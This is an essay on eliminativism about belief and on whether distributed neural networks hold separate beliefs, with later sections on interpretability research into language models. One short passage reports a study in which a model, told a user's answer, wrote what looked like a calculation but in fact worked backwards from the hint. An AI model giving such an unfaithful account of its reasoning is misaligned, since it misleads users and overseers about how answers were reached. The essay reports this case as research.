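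A later objection is that prediction doesn't require laws. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed that people predict others largely by imagining themselves in the others' place and seeing what they would decide. We may well guess that Jay will avoid the party this way. But this gives beliefs only limited protection, because someone who predicts this way still says that Jay believes Sally will be there, and that statement could be false even if no theory lay behind it.

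### Its record

Churchland's list of things folk psychology leaves unexplained includes mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, memory, visual illusions and the ability to hit a moving car with a snowball. Clark replies in *Dealing in Futures* that nobody ever offered folk psychology as an account of such things, which seems fair for sleep and for throwing snowballs.

Churchland argues that infants have to acquire the skill of handling propositional attitudes, so learning cannot fundamentally consist in handling them. This is a good argument against Fodor, whom Churchland names in a footnote and who thought that infants have an inner language from the start. It is weaker against ordinary people, who talk about what a child has come to believe without having any opinion on how babies learn before they can believe anything.

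Churchland argues that explanation by mental states has stagnated. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but over two or three thousand years they have withdrawn such explanations from everything except humans and the higher animals. Even there, Churchland says, we do hardly better than Sophocles. The retreat seems reasonable, though, since people should give up an explanation where it fails and keep it where it works. Psychologists also still appeal to mental states. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, a largely sympathetic review of Churchland's 1989 book *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, points out that research on how people think about one another openly uses them and has been productive.

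### The alchemist's defence

Churchland thinks that folk psychology's greatest weakness is its poor fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience form one connected account of human beings, and beliefs and desires so far have no place in it. The standard reply comes from functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. On their view, looking for belief among the neurons is like looking for what makes something a mousetrap among the atoms of its wood.

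Churchland replies with an analogy to alchemy. On one version of the alchemists' theory, four spirits gave substances their properties, and the spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. Chemists eventually dropped the spirits. But suppose an alchemist had redefined "ensouled by mercury" as the functional state of being disposed to reflect light, melt when heated and so on. Discoveries about atoms could then never have refuted the theory, because it would no longer have been a claim about what matter is made of. The same trick would have saved phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

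The story shows that a functional definition doesn't by itself protect a concept from elimination, but not that beliefs are like the four spirits. Alchemy failed because its categories grouped substances badly, which made its predictions poor, whereas Churchland concedes that ordinary people predict one another with remarkable success. Whether "believes that the shop is shut" groups people usefully is a separate question from whether neuroscientists have a word for it.

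The fourth premise is the weakest. Astronomers kept the stars when they gave up the sphere that was supposed to carry them around once a day. Chemists, by contrast, abandoned phlogiston completely, and nobody has a rule for how wrong a theory must be before we should reject its objects too. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski describe a range of outcomes, from slight to radical revision, and mention genes, electricity and caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. They note that light did not disappear when physicists explained it as electromagnetic radiation. So even if folk psychology is badly mistaken, beliefs could still exist, as the stars do. According to McCauley, Paul Churchland later allowed that neuroscience might explain the propositional attitudes instead of eliminating them, and insisted only that something better could still displace them.

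### Whether the denial refutes itself

Many critics have thought that eliminativism about belief is incoherent, which would make further debate about it unnecessary. As Churchland reports their argument, a string of sounds means something only if it expresses a speaker's belief and intention. If eliminativism is true, nobody has beliefs or intentions, so the sentence that states it is meaningless noise and cannot be true.

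Churchland answers that the first step is a theory of meaning that takes beliefs for granted. Anyone who denies that there are beliefs will also deny that theory, so the contradiction could equally well count against the theory. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland, in which an imagined seventeenth-century philosopher holds that living things are alive because they contain vital spirit. When somebody denies that vital spirit exists, the philosopher replies, "If you were right, you would have no vital spirit, so you would be dead, and dead people make no meaningful statements." This reply assumes the theory of life that is in dispute.

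This answer is sound, since an argument cannot use as a premise what its opponent denies. But the people who gave up vital spirit could eventually say what being alive consists in, and eliminativism is incomplete, though not contradictory, until it can similarly say what meaning something consists in. Churchland is better placed to explain this than someone who denies that any inner state is about anything, because he can say that a speaker's words express an inner state that represents the world, so long as that state is a pattern of activation and not an attitude to a sentence. The philosophers Lynne Rudder Baker and Hilary Putnam pressed another version of the charge, that eliminativism leaves no room for truth, and Churchland was willing to look for some other measure of cognitive success.

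### Mines and rocks

In 1981 Churchland had little to offer in place of beliefs. He imagined a future theory on which a sentence that somebody sincerely accepts is a one-dimensional projection of a solid in four or five dimensions. He also compared the cable that joins the halves of the brain, which has some 200 million fibres and can carry at least 200 million bits a second, with spoken English, which carries fewer than 500. He concluded that language is a narrow and late addition to a much richer kind of activity, and a poor model for that activity as a whole.

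A few years later, he found something more definite in neural networks. One of his main examples is a network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained in 1988 to tell the sonar echo of an undersea mine from that of a rock. They bounced sound off a metal cylinder, standing in for the mine, and off rocks of similar shape. They then turned each echo into 60 numbers for its energy in different frequency bands. The network had 60 input units, a middle or "hidden" layer of up to 24 units, and two output units, one for metal and one for rock. Training adjusted the weights a little after each error, as in the Paris and Berlin network.

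With 12 hidden units, the network learned nearly all of its 104 training echoes and classified about 90 per cent of 104 new ones correctly. Without a hidden layer, it got only 73 per cent right. A program that gave each new echo the label of the most similar training echo got 83 per cent, so the network relied on something more predictive than overall resemblance between echoes. Trained human listeners did about as well as the network.

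Each echo gives each of the 12 hidden units a value between 0 and 1, and together these values define a point in a 12-dimensional space. Training divides this space into a region for metal echoes and another for rock echoes. On Churchland's account, these regions are the network's concepts. A region's prototype is its centre point or central part (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth 2019, *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*). For example, if there were only two hidden units, a typical mine echo might produce (0.9, 0.2) and a typical rock echo (0.2, 0.8). A new echo at (0.8, 0.3) would then be 0.14 from the mine prototype and 0.78 from the rock prototype, so it would count as a fairly typical mine.

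The network, however, never measures these distances. Each output unit multiplies the hidden values by its weights and adds the results. If the mine unit's weights are 1 and −1, the typical mine gets a total of 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, while an atypical echo at (1, 0) gets 1. The response is strongest far from the border with the rocks, not at the prototype. "Prototype" therefore describes well where echoes land in this network, but not how the network sorts them. In networks whose activity circulates until it settles, a prototype can play a part in the processing itself, because it can be a stable pattern that nearby patterns move towards.

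Gorman and Sejnowski used metal cylinders rather than mines, which raises the question of what the mine region represents. Clark describes the answer the Churchlands gave in 1981. They assign an inner state "calibrational content", which is whatever the state reliably indicates in the system's surroundings, as the height of the alcohol in a thermometer indicates temperature. The region therefore indicated metal cylinders in the tests, and might indicate mines aboard a minesweeper. Churchland needs inner states to have content even when they match no English word, and this account allows that. It doesn't yet solve the disjunction problem, which arises here for any rock that lands in the mine region.

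### Concepts, learning and theories

If concepts are regions, learning means changing the weights so that they divide the space differently. The learner need not state or test a hypothesis, so Churchland rejects Fodor's claim that one must be able to represent an idea before learning it. Large, sudden changes of mind are harder to explain, because training changes weights slowly. Churchland's favoured explanation is that people often apply an existing concept to new material. When Christiaan Huygens came to think of light as a wave in the seventeenth century, he already had a concept of waves from sound and water and only needed to apply it to light. McCauley objects that this describes what Huygens achieved without explaining how he found the analogy.

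To explain something is also to activate the right prototype. McCauley's example is a biologist who recognises some squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA and at once understands why they play no central part in a certain kind of cell division. Such understanding often comes all at once, as recognising a face does, and this suddenness is hard to account for if understanding consists in deriving one sentence from others.

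It is less clear whether a person's concepts should be identified with the regions or with the weights. Two networks can divide their spaces in nearly the same way with very different weights. Churchland says that people behave alike because their spaces are similarly divided. He also says that explaining how concepts change requires looking at the weights, because networks with matching regions may respond differently to further training. McCauley sees a tension between these claims. One could reply that the regions explain a learner's current behavior and the weights explain how further training will change it, but then an account of conceptual change has to mention both.

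Churchland stretches the word "theory" furthest. He came to treat a theory as a learned way of dividing up a space, rather than as a set of sentences. Since every step beyond the sense organs passes through weights that experience has shaped, he counts even perception as theoretical. By that standard, the sonar network has a theory of mines. This creates a problem for his 1981 argument. Clark notes that in 1981 Churchland supposed that people store folk psychology as general sentences, but later took it to be a stock of prototypes of typical configurations of beliefs and desires. The argument's first premise relied on a close resemblance between the laws of folk psychology and Newton's laws. If people store no such laws, calling folk psychology a theory means only that they have learned to sort one another's behaviour, and a way of sorting can be crude without being false in the way that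 a law can.

Churchland also thought that networks show why simple theories are better, because a network with too many hidden units can deal with its training examples one by one and then does badly on new ones. This argument now looks weaker. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that as networks grow past the size at which they can memorise their training data, their performance on new data often starts to improve again.

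### Whether two networks can share a concept

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised the best-known objection to Churchland's positive theory in 1992. Churchland says that two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space, so he has to explain when two people have the same space. Their brains have different numbers of neurons with different connections, so the dimensions do not match. One could say that the spaces are the same if their dimensions mean the same thing, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning. And if no two brains have the same space, then on this theory no two people ever think the same thing.

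Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the dimensions do not matter, because one can compare the distances between points. Suppose one network has two hidden units and another has three, and they respond to three colours as follows.

| | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Yellow | (0.3, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.7) |
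| Blue | (0, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) |

No unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other. But in the first network, red is 0.3 from yellow and 0.4 from blue, and yellow is 0.5 from blue. In the second, the corresponding distances are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each is twice as large, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, the highest possible. In general, m examples give m(m − 1)/2 distances in each network, and the correlation between the two lists measures how similar the spaces are. Rotating, shifting, reflecting or uniformly enlarging a space does not change the correlation.

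Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that learned to classify 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Different networks received the samples in different codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. One code gave 12 numbers for the light at different wavelengths, another turned these into 96 ones and zeros, and a third spread each number over several units. The fourth gave only the sample's place in the list. After training, networks with the same code had correlations above 0.87, despite starting from different random weights. Networks with different codes had correlations above 0.8, except for those with the list code, which agreed with the others somewhat less. In further experiments, Laakso and Cottrell found similar spaces in networks with different numbers of hidden units.

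This refutes the claim that nobody could ever compare two such spaces, but it is less clear what it shows about content. All the networks learned to give the same five answers, so each had to group the reds together and separate them from the blues, and that alone would make the distances in different networks correlate. Laakso and Cottrell also had to match points across networks, which they could do because they knew which colour sample had produced each point. A network that sorted smells could have a space of exactly the same shape as one that sorted colours, but nobody would say that its patterns were about colours. If the patterns are about colour because colour samples produced them, then their content depends partly on causes in the world, and geometry alone does not determine it.

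In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues took models that turn whole texts into lists of numbers and trained a translator from one model's space to another's without ever showing it the same text in both. The translated points were close to where the second model would have put the texts, with a similarity of up to 0.92 (the maximum is 1). So the models' spaces are alike enough for a program to work out which parts correspond without matching examples. This is a much stronger result than Laakso and Cottrell's. But the models had all learned from human writing, which may explain much of the similarity.

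In 2026, Gröger and colleagues followed up on the claim that all large models are converging on one picture of reality, and their results are less encouraging. After they corrected for chance matches, models of images and models of text still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours, but no longer on how far apart the neighbours are. Laakso and Cottrell compared distances. If Churchland wants a notion of shared content that covers very different learners, he may have to settle for the coarser "has the same neighbours". That might be enough for communication. Two people can discuss dogs if they both put dogs near wolves and far from light bulbs, even if they disagree about how near. Neither study provides the strict sameness of thought that Fodor and Lepore wanted.

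### Churchland and language models

These results are one reason to go back to Churchland's work. The philosopher Matthew Brown, whose dissertation committee Churchland chaired, gives others in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, April 2026). Churchland developed his theory of concepts, inference and understanding for artificial networks, so it applies to language models whether or not the brain resembles them. Today's networks have a different design, but Brown points out that they still consist of layers of units joined by weights. He also thinks people who deny that language models reason or understand often rely on a folk-psychological picture, in which reasoning is a series of sentences that obeys logical rules. If Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of patterns in a space that maps some subject, and a language model with a good enough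 map reasons about that subject.

Brown is right that one cannot dismiss a language model just because its inner workings are not sentences, since on Churchland's view ours are not either. But the positive half of the argument needs more support, because a network with random weights also transforms patterns. The argument depends on whether the model's space maps the world, which only research on particular models can show. Language models also fit poorly with Churchland's view of language. He regarded it as a peripheral skill that a brain picks up after it can perceive and act, whereas a language model learns from sentences first. Many current models also do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps in words. Brown acknowledges that such models get their knowledge of the world second-hand, through language, which Churchland distrusted.

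### Beliefs without inner sentences

Clark accepts nearly everything Churchland says about the brain but rejects his conclusion about belief. Churchland had written that because neuroscience is unlikely to find sentences in the head, or anything else that matches individual beliefs and desires, he was willing to infer that folk psychology is false. Clark replies that people use sentences to describe all sorts of things, including geology and cooking, without supposing that those things contain sentences. When we say that Pepa believes the sun will shine, we use an English sentence to pick out her state without specifying what that state is made of.

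He makes the point with the sonar network. Most people would hesitate to say that it believes there is a mine ahead, but they would hesitate just as much over a classical machine with rules and symbols that could only sort echoes. Both lack the wide range of abilities that we expect of a believer, and inner sentences would not supply them.

On Clark's view, a belief is a fact about the whole person. Somebody who thinks a film starts at eleven, when it starts at ten, will arrive late, give friends the wrong time and be surprised at the door. Many separate networks in the brain may contribute to this, and studies of brain damage suggest that abilities we think of as single, such as recognising everyday objects, consist of unexpected parts. It is still true that the person had the wrong time in mind. Clark compares folk psychology to a household thermometer, which is not faulty just because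 it cannot identify an illness.

Churchland answers that a defence this permissive would also have saved alchemy. Clark replies that ascribing beliefs to people does commit us to some claims about what is inside them. If someone turned out to draw everything they say from a store of ready-made replies, like Ned Block's imaginary machine, we would have to withdraw the claim that memories of past experience cause what they say. Evidence about a person's inner workings could therefore in principle count against their having beliefs, though the mere absence of inner sentences does not.

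Clark seems to have the stronger argument. Churchland's case counts against Fodor's theory that beliefs are sentences in the head, and Clark shows that ordinary people are not committed to that theory. But they may be committed to more than Clark allows. We commonly say that a person acted on one belief and not on another that would have led to the same act. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that we cannot draw this distinction for a network that stores all its information in the same weights.

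## Whether a distributed network can hold separate beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that some neural networks cannot satisfy an assumption they find throughout folk psychology. They illustrate the assumption with Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some email and talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both there. Either desire would have been enough to take her there, yet people easily accept that on this occasion she went only to see her assistant and the email had nothing to do with it.

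They call the assumption propositional modularity. It credits beliefs and desires with three properties.

- *Functionally discrete:* a person can gain or lose one of them while the others stay as they were. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
- *Semantically interpretable:* each has a content, and general laws about people mention that content. People who see a dog nearby, for instance, typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
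- *Causally active:* each can help to produce actions and further beliefs, though it may also sit idle, as Alice's wish to send email did.

The argument itself is short.

1. If there are beliefs, they are states with all three properties.
2. In certain networks, no state has all three.
3. So if human memory is a network of that kind, there are no beliefs.

The argument rules out beliefs only if human memory is such a network, and Ramsey and colleagues offer no evidence that it is. They point out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that there are beliefs can reverse the argument and conclude that human memory must work in some other way. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument for that reason. They also accept that the things a theory describes may exist even if the theory is discarded. They think beliefs would be rejected along with the theory, as caloric was, because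 nothing in these networks is enough like a belief to identify with one, but they admit that this is a judgement call.

The argument concerns networks that spread each piece of information over many weights and whose individual hidden units do not stand for anything. It applies only if their builders offer them as accounts of thinking itself, because a network that merely served as hardware for a classical program would be compatible with Fodor's account of belief.

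### Sixteen sentences, and then one more

To show what they mean, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input is a sentence coded in ones and zeros, with eight digits for the subject and eight for the predicate. An output near 1 counts as "true" and one near 0 as "false".

| Sentence | Subject | Predicate | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
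| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

Network A was trained on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It then classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training set.

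Training adjusted 73 numbers in Network A: 64 weights into the hidden units, four weights out of them, and five biases, which are constants that the hidden and output units add to their totals. Ramsey and colleagues say that many of these numbers contribute to any one answer, and that each number helps to encode many sentences. Older psychological models often stored each fact at its own labelled node, so a researcher could delete one node and leave the rest alone. Network A has no such node for the fact that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether that stored fact played a part in a particular answer.

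Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, but added "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added fact. Training on a few more or a few fewer sentences could produce endless further networks that all encode the information that dogs have fur. They say these networks have no features of their units and weights in common that could appear in a scientific law. Folk psychology, however, treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that matters for predicting what they do.

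The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that compute the same function can have very different weights. The four hidden units, along with their connections, can be rearranged in 4! = 24 ways without changing any answer. If the units use the usual S-shaped function, for which f(−z) = 1 − f(z), one can also reverse the sign of all the input to a hidden unit and compensate at the output, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of each arrangement. So at least 24 × 16 = 384 settings of the 73 numbers compute the same function. Two networks trained on the *same* sixteen sentences from different random starting weights would probably look about as different as A and B do.

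The code in the table also allows a much tidier way to add the fact. The first two digits of the predicate are 0 in all sixteen of Network A's sentences, and an input of 0 contributes nothing, so the eight connections from those two input units do not affect any of the sixteen answers. Somebody could change only those eight weights in the finished Network A, making them strong enough to switch each hidden unit fully on or fully off, whichever raises the output. The network would then accept "Fish have eggs", and its sixteen old answers would stay exactly the same. It would also accept "Dogs have eggs", so it would not have gained quite the right belief, and ordinary training would not have produced this result. Still, the new answer would depend on all four hidden units, which also produce the other sixteen answers, and somebody could add or remove it without changing those.

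### Whether shared weights must act together

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) attack what they take to be an assumption of the argument, that whenever the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They built a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, one can add a representation to this network or delete one from it, even though the network stores representations in a distributed way.

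Simple arithmetic shows that the assumption is false. Take a unit with two inputs and weights of 4 and −2. For the input (1, 1) it gives 4 − 2 = 2, and for the input (1, −1) it gives 4 + 2 = 6. Both weights are at work each time. But one can split the pair of weights into two parts:

(4, −2) = (1, 1) + (3, −3)

When the input is (1, 1), the first part contributes 1 + 1 = 2 and the second contributes 3 − 3 = 0. When the input is (1, −1), the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 6. Each response therefore comes from its own part of the weights. Subtracting (3, −3) from the weights removes the second response and leaves the first unchanged, as Henry's nap removed one belief.

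Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that no features of their model were both truly distributed and causally discrete. One could object similarly here that the first split has no special standing, since the weights also equal (5, 0) + (−1, −2) and any number of other sums. The best answer is that the unit actually receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), and only the first split gives each of them its own part. That seems a good enough reason, but it works so neatly because the two inputs don't overlap (the products of their matching entries add up to 0). Network A's sentences overlap heavily, and its hidden units do more than add. Distributed storage therefore doesn't settle whether a network keeps its contents apart, and each network has to be checked individually.

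On whether networks that encode the same fact have anything in common, Ramsey was more inclined to agree with his critics.

### Descriptions at a higher level

Clark considered what such networks share in *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989), a year before the argument appeared. He holds that a good higher-level description can group mechanisms that are physically quite different, and that "believes that dogs have fur" may do this even if it picks out no separate state inside anyone.

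The standard illustration is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn written English into speech sounds. They averaged its hidden-unit activity for each letter-sound pairing, then repeatedly joined the closest patterns or groups until they had a tree. The tree's main division was between vowels and consonants, though nobody had given the network that distinction. Networks with different random starting weights ended up with very different weights but much the same tree, so the similarity would not have been visible from the weights alone.

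This is a good reply to the claim that such networks form a hopelessly varied set. The groups reflect how the network works, since patterns that lie close together have similar effects on the next layer. However, Thornton (1994) considered similar analyses of networks trained on sentences and noted that the same sort of linguistic category appears directly in counts of which words occur together. Some of what a tree displays may therefore be the structure of English, which any analysis of English text would find.

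Clusters are also groups of activation patterns, and Ramsey and colleagues had already argued against identifying beliefs with activation patterns. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they hardly ever think about it, and a person has thousands of beliefs at once. Activation patterns are momentary, and a layer has only one at a time. Ramsey and colleagues also reject the proposal that a belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern. Such a disposition would last, but they argue that dispositions in a network like theirs cannot be active one at a time. The network may be disposed to react in one way to p and in another to q, but they see no way to make sense of the claim that its disposition towards q did, or did not, help to cause its reaction to p.

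Clark later proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number, would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. This test does not require each belief to be a separate part inside the person.

Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), answers with a detective story from the original paper. The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and either belief is enough to convince him that the butler is lying. Suppose he thinks only of the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the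 same conclusion. Clark's test therefore wrongly implies that the belief about the train did not cause his conclusion. Stich says such cases are ordinary, since people often have more than one good reason for what they think. Alice likewise had two reasons for going to her office.

One can repair the test by holding the other reason still. Let T be 1 if Clouseau's belief about the train comes into play, and H be 1 if he has the belief about the hotel. The hotel is a back-up, B, which comes into play only when the train does not, and C is his conclusion:

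B = H and not T  
C = T or B

In the story T and H are both 1, so B is 0 and C is 1. Changing T to 0 turns B on, and C stays at 1, which is Stich's difficulty. But if T is changed to 0 while B is held at its actual value of 0, C falls to 0. This agrees with common sense, which is that he relied on the train. Changing H to 0 while T stays at 1 has no effect.

The repair requires a B that can be held fixed. B could be one of the two parts of the weights in the arithmetic example, so it need not be a separate piece of the machine. But Clark can't rely only on facts about the whole person, and to that extent Ramsey and colleagues were right that the question about Alice is about what is inside her.

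### What people suppose about the insides of a believer

Egan accepts that folk psychology treats beliefs as inner causes and assumes something like propositional modularity. (She has a small reservation about losing beliefs one at a time, since if Henry forgets that the keys are in the refrigerator, he also loses the belief that something is in the refrigerator.) But she denies that a state has to be a separate part of a network to be discrete and active in the sense that matters to folk psychology. Higher-level causes often have no special status in the theory of what they are made of. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, whose make-up she expects to be of no theoretical interest to biochemists. This is a poor example, because the mutation changes a single letter of the DNA and is a textbook case of biochemistry explaining a disease. But other examples support her, such as a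 traffic jam, which can make someone late even though traffic jams are not a category in mechanics.

Her own view, which she calls minimalism, is that people think of beliefs as inner states that have content and cause behaviour, without having an opinion about how the brain realises them. Her best evidence is that children use the concepts of belief and desire competently by age six or seven but show no sign of a theory about inner architecture. Some discoveries could still undermine folk psychology. If most apparent people turned out to be robots that Martians steered by remote control, for example, their own beliefs would not be causing their behaviour. Similarly, courts would not convict someone of murder for killing under a hypnotist's control.

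Egan is surely right that nobody needs a view about weights and units to say why Alice went to her office. But people can make a claim without knowing what would make it true. If they say that only one of Alice's desires moved her, they imply that something in her was different from when the other desire did. If her brain were built so that no such difference was possible, they would be wrong about her, even if they hadn't meant to say anything about brains. Minimalism therefore weakens the argument of Ramsey and colleagues by removing the requirement for separate parts, but the requirement for some inner difference remains.

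Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, came to think that philosophers, including himself, should not try to settle from an armchair what ordinary people believe about belief. In the book he was reviewing, Clark had moved further away from inner causes, denying that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforwardly causal. Clark had also added two requirements for having concepts: a conscious mental life and the ability to judge that one has misapplied a concept. Stich observed that his cat probably couldn't meet the second requirement, and that his family would vigorously reject the implication that it had no beliefs. *What is Folk Psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1993) distinguishes several things philosophers have meant by "folk psychology" and points out that on some of these readings it makes no claims, and so cannot make false ones.

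By then Stich also doubted the step from "folk psychology is badly wrong" to "there are no beliefs". Whether the word "belief" would still refer to something depends on how words refer. If a word refers only to what fits nearly everything the theory says, then small errors in a theory would imply that almost nothing it describes exists. If a word refers to whatever people were in causal contact with when they introduced it, then "phlogiston" might turn out to refer to oxygen, and phlogiston would exist. In 1990 he and his co-authors had hoped for a theory in between. A year later he thought there is often no fact about whether terms from seriously mistaken theories refer. This doubt doesn't affect the dispute about networks, because one can still ask whether a network has states with the three properties, whatever they are called.

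### More features than units

Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that their networks might keep each fact separate in a way that is not obvious from the weights, just as a word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still be able to delete it. They conceded that this was possible and that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they said it was up to their critics to find one. Researchers who study large language models have since spent years looking for something similar, for other reasons.

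Single units in these models usually respond to a jumble of unrelated things. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied a likely explanation in very small networks. It is called superposition, and it means that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a *direction* in the space of activations. Suppose that a layer has two units and has to keep track of three features, and that it represents them by three arrows at equal angles:

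a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by the numbers in that feature's arrow, adds the results, and sets any negative total to zero. If only a is present, the totals are 1 for a and −0.5 for each of the others, so the final readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If a and b are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are too weak but still identify the right two features. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. So the scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. It suits text well, because most things a text could be about are absent from most sentences.

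Superposition is the kind of distributed representation that worried Ramsey and colleagues. The first unit contributes to all three features. Yet when a and b are both present, subtracting (1, 0) from the activations removes a and leaves exactly b.

In a real model nobody knows the arrows in advance. The usual way to look for them is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activations x from a long list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, of which only a few may be active at once. One common version minimises

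|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x′ is the rebuilt pattern, the features are never negative, and λ sets the penalty for using many of them. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large model of that year. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

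That experiment shows that a feature can have a strong effect, but it hardly shows that the effect is sensible. A better test changes an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". They traced how features influenced one another and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which the prompt does not mention. The Texas features, along with features for naming a capital, led to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put in features for California taken from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta". The replacement had the effect that a belief about a different state would have had, and left the rest of the task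 unchanged. The researchers also found a weaker, direct path from Dallas to Austin, and could see how much each path contributed to the answer.

Another of their examples is even closer to Alice's case. They asked the model to work out a sum involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the trace showed that it had started from the user's 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate figure that would produce it. Judging by the written answer alone, that figure could have come from either a calculation or the hint, but only the hint had been active.

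A trained network can also have a back-up like Clouseau's. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another, copy the name. When the researchers disabled the heads that normally do this, others that had been doing little took over, and performance barely dropped. Removing the first group would therefore have wrongly suggested that it did not matter. The researchers could measure each head's direct contribution by holding the rest of the network at its normal values, as in the repaired version of Clark's test. This shows that the question about back-ups can have an answer in a trained network, but because attention heads are separate by design, it does not show that the question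 has an answer wherever storage is distributed.

### Whose list of features?

These experiments would be more persuasive if every researcher found the same features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, varying only the random starting weights. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent were shared. The amount of overlap also depended on the type of autoencoder. They concluded that researchers should treat a set of these features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as an inventory of what the model uses.

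Patrick Leask and colleagues reported in the same year that the size of the list also matters. Larger autoencoders found features that smaller ones had missed, and features that looked basic could be divided further. One for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. If there is no clear point at which to stop dividing, it is unclear which list gives the model's own units.

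Anton Korznikov and colleagues reported a more damaging result in 2026. They tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of these features, while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On real models, autoencoders with partly random features that training was not allowed to improve did almost as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests, including one that altered features to change what the model did. So changing a model's behaviour by altering a feature is poor evidence that the model itself uses that feature.

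Interventions can also mislead because an altered pattern may be one that the network never produces by itself, and it may act through connections that are normally idle. Another problem arises if researchers allow any translation, however complicated, between a network's states and the steps of a procedure. Under fairly weak assumptions, they can then always find a perfect match, so finding one is no evidence that the network follows the procedure. Sparse autoencoders are less open to this objection because they rebuild a pattern by adding vectors.

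The pair of weights (4, −2) could be split in many ways, and an analyst who chose a different split would have been wrong about which part was idle but right that the two responses were separable. Something similar may be true of the Dallas experiment. Different autoencoders could divide the model's representation of Texas differently, which would undermine the claim that the model has exactly one internal state for Texas. The coarser claim that the model reached its answer through something to do with Texas has better support, because swapping in several other places produced the right capital for each. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their traces gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody can yet say how typical the clear cases are.

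### Alice and Henry again

In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues asked for a serious reason to think that a network like theirs keeps its contents separate. Superposition provides one, because it shows that the same units can represent many things while each thing can still be removed separately. The Dallas experiment suggests that large models use this when they reason. So even if every unit takes part in many representations, it doesn't follow that no representation is active by itself. For a question like Alice's, about which of two states was at work on one occasion, the cosine and Dallas experiments come about as close to an answer as a critic could have hoped for.

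They could have kept their conclusion, because it is conditional and doesn't cover networks whose states have the three properties. But they would have had to give up the expectation that distributed storage is enough to bring a network under that conclusion. The experiments also would not have shown whether the conclusion applies to the human brain.

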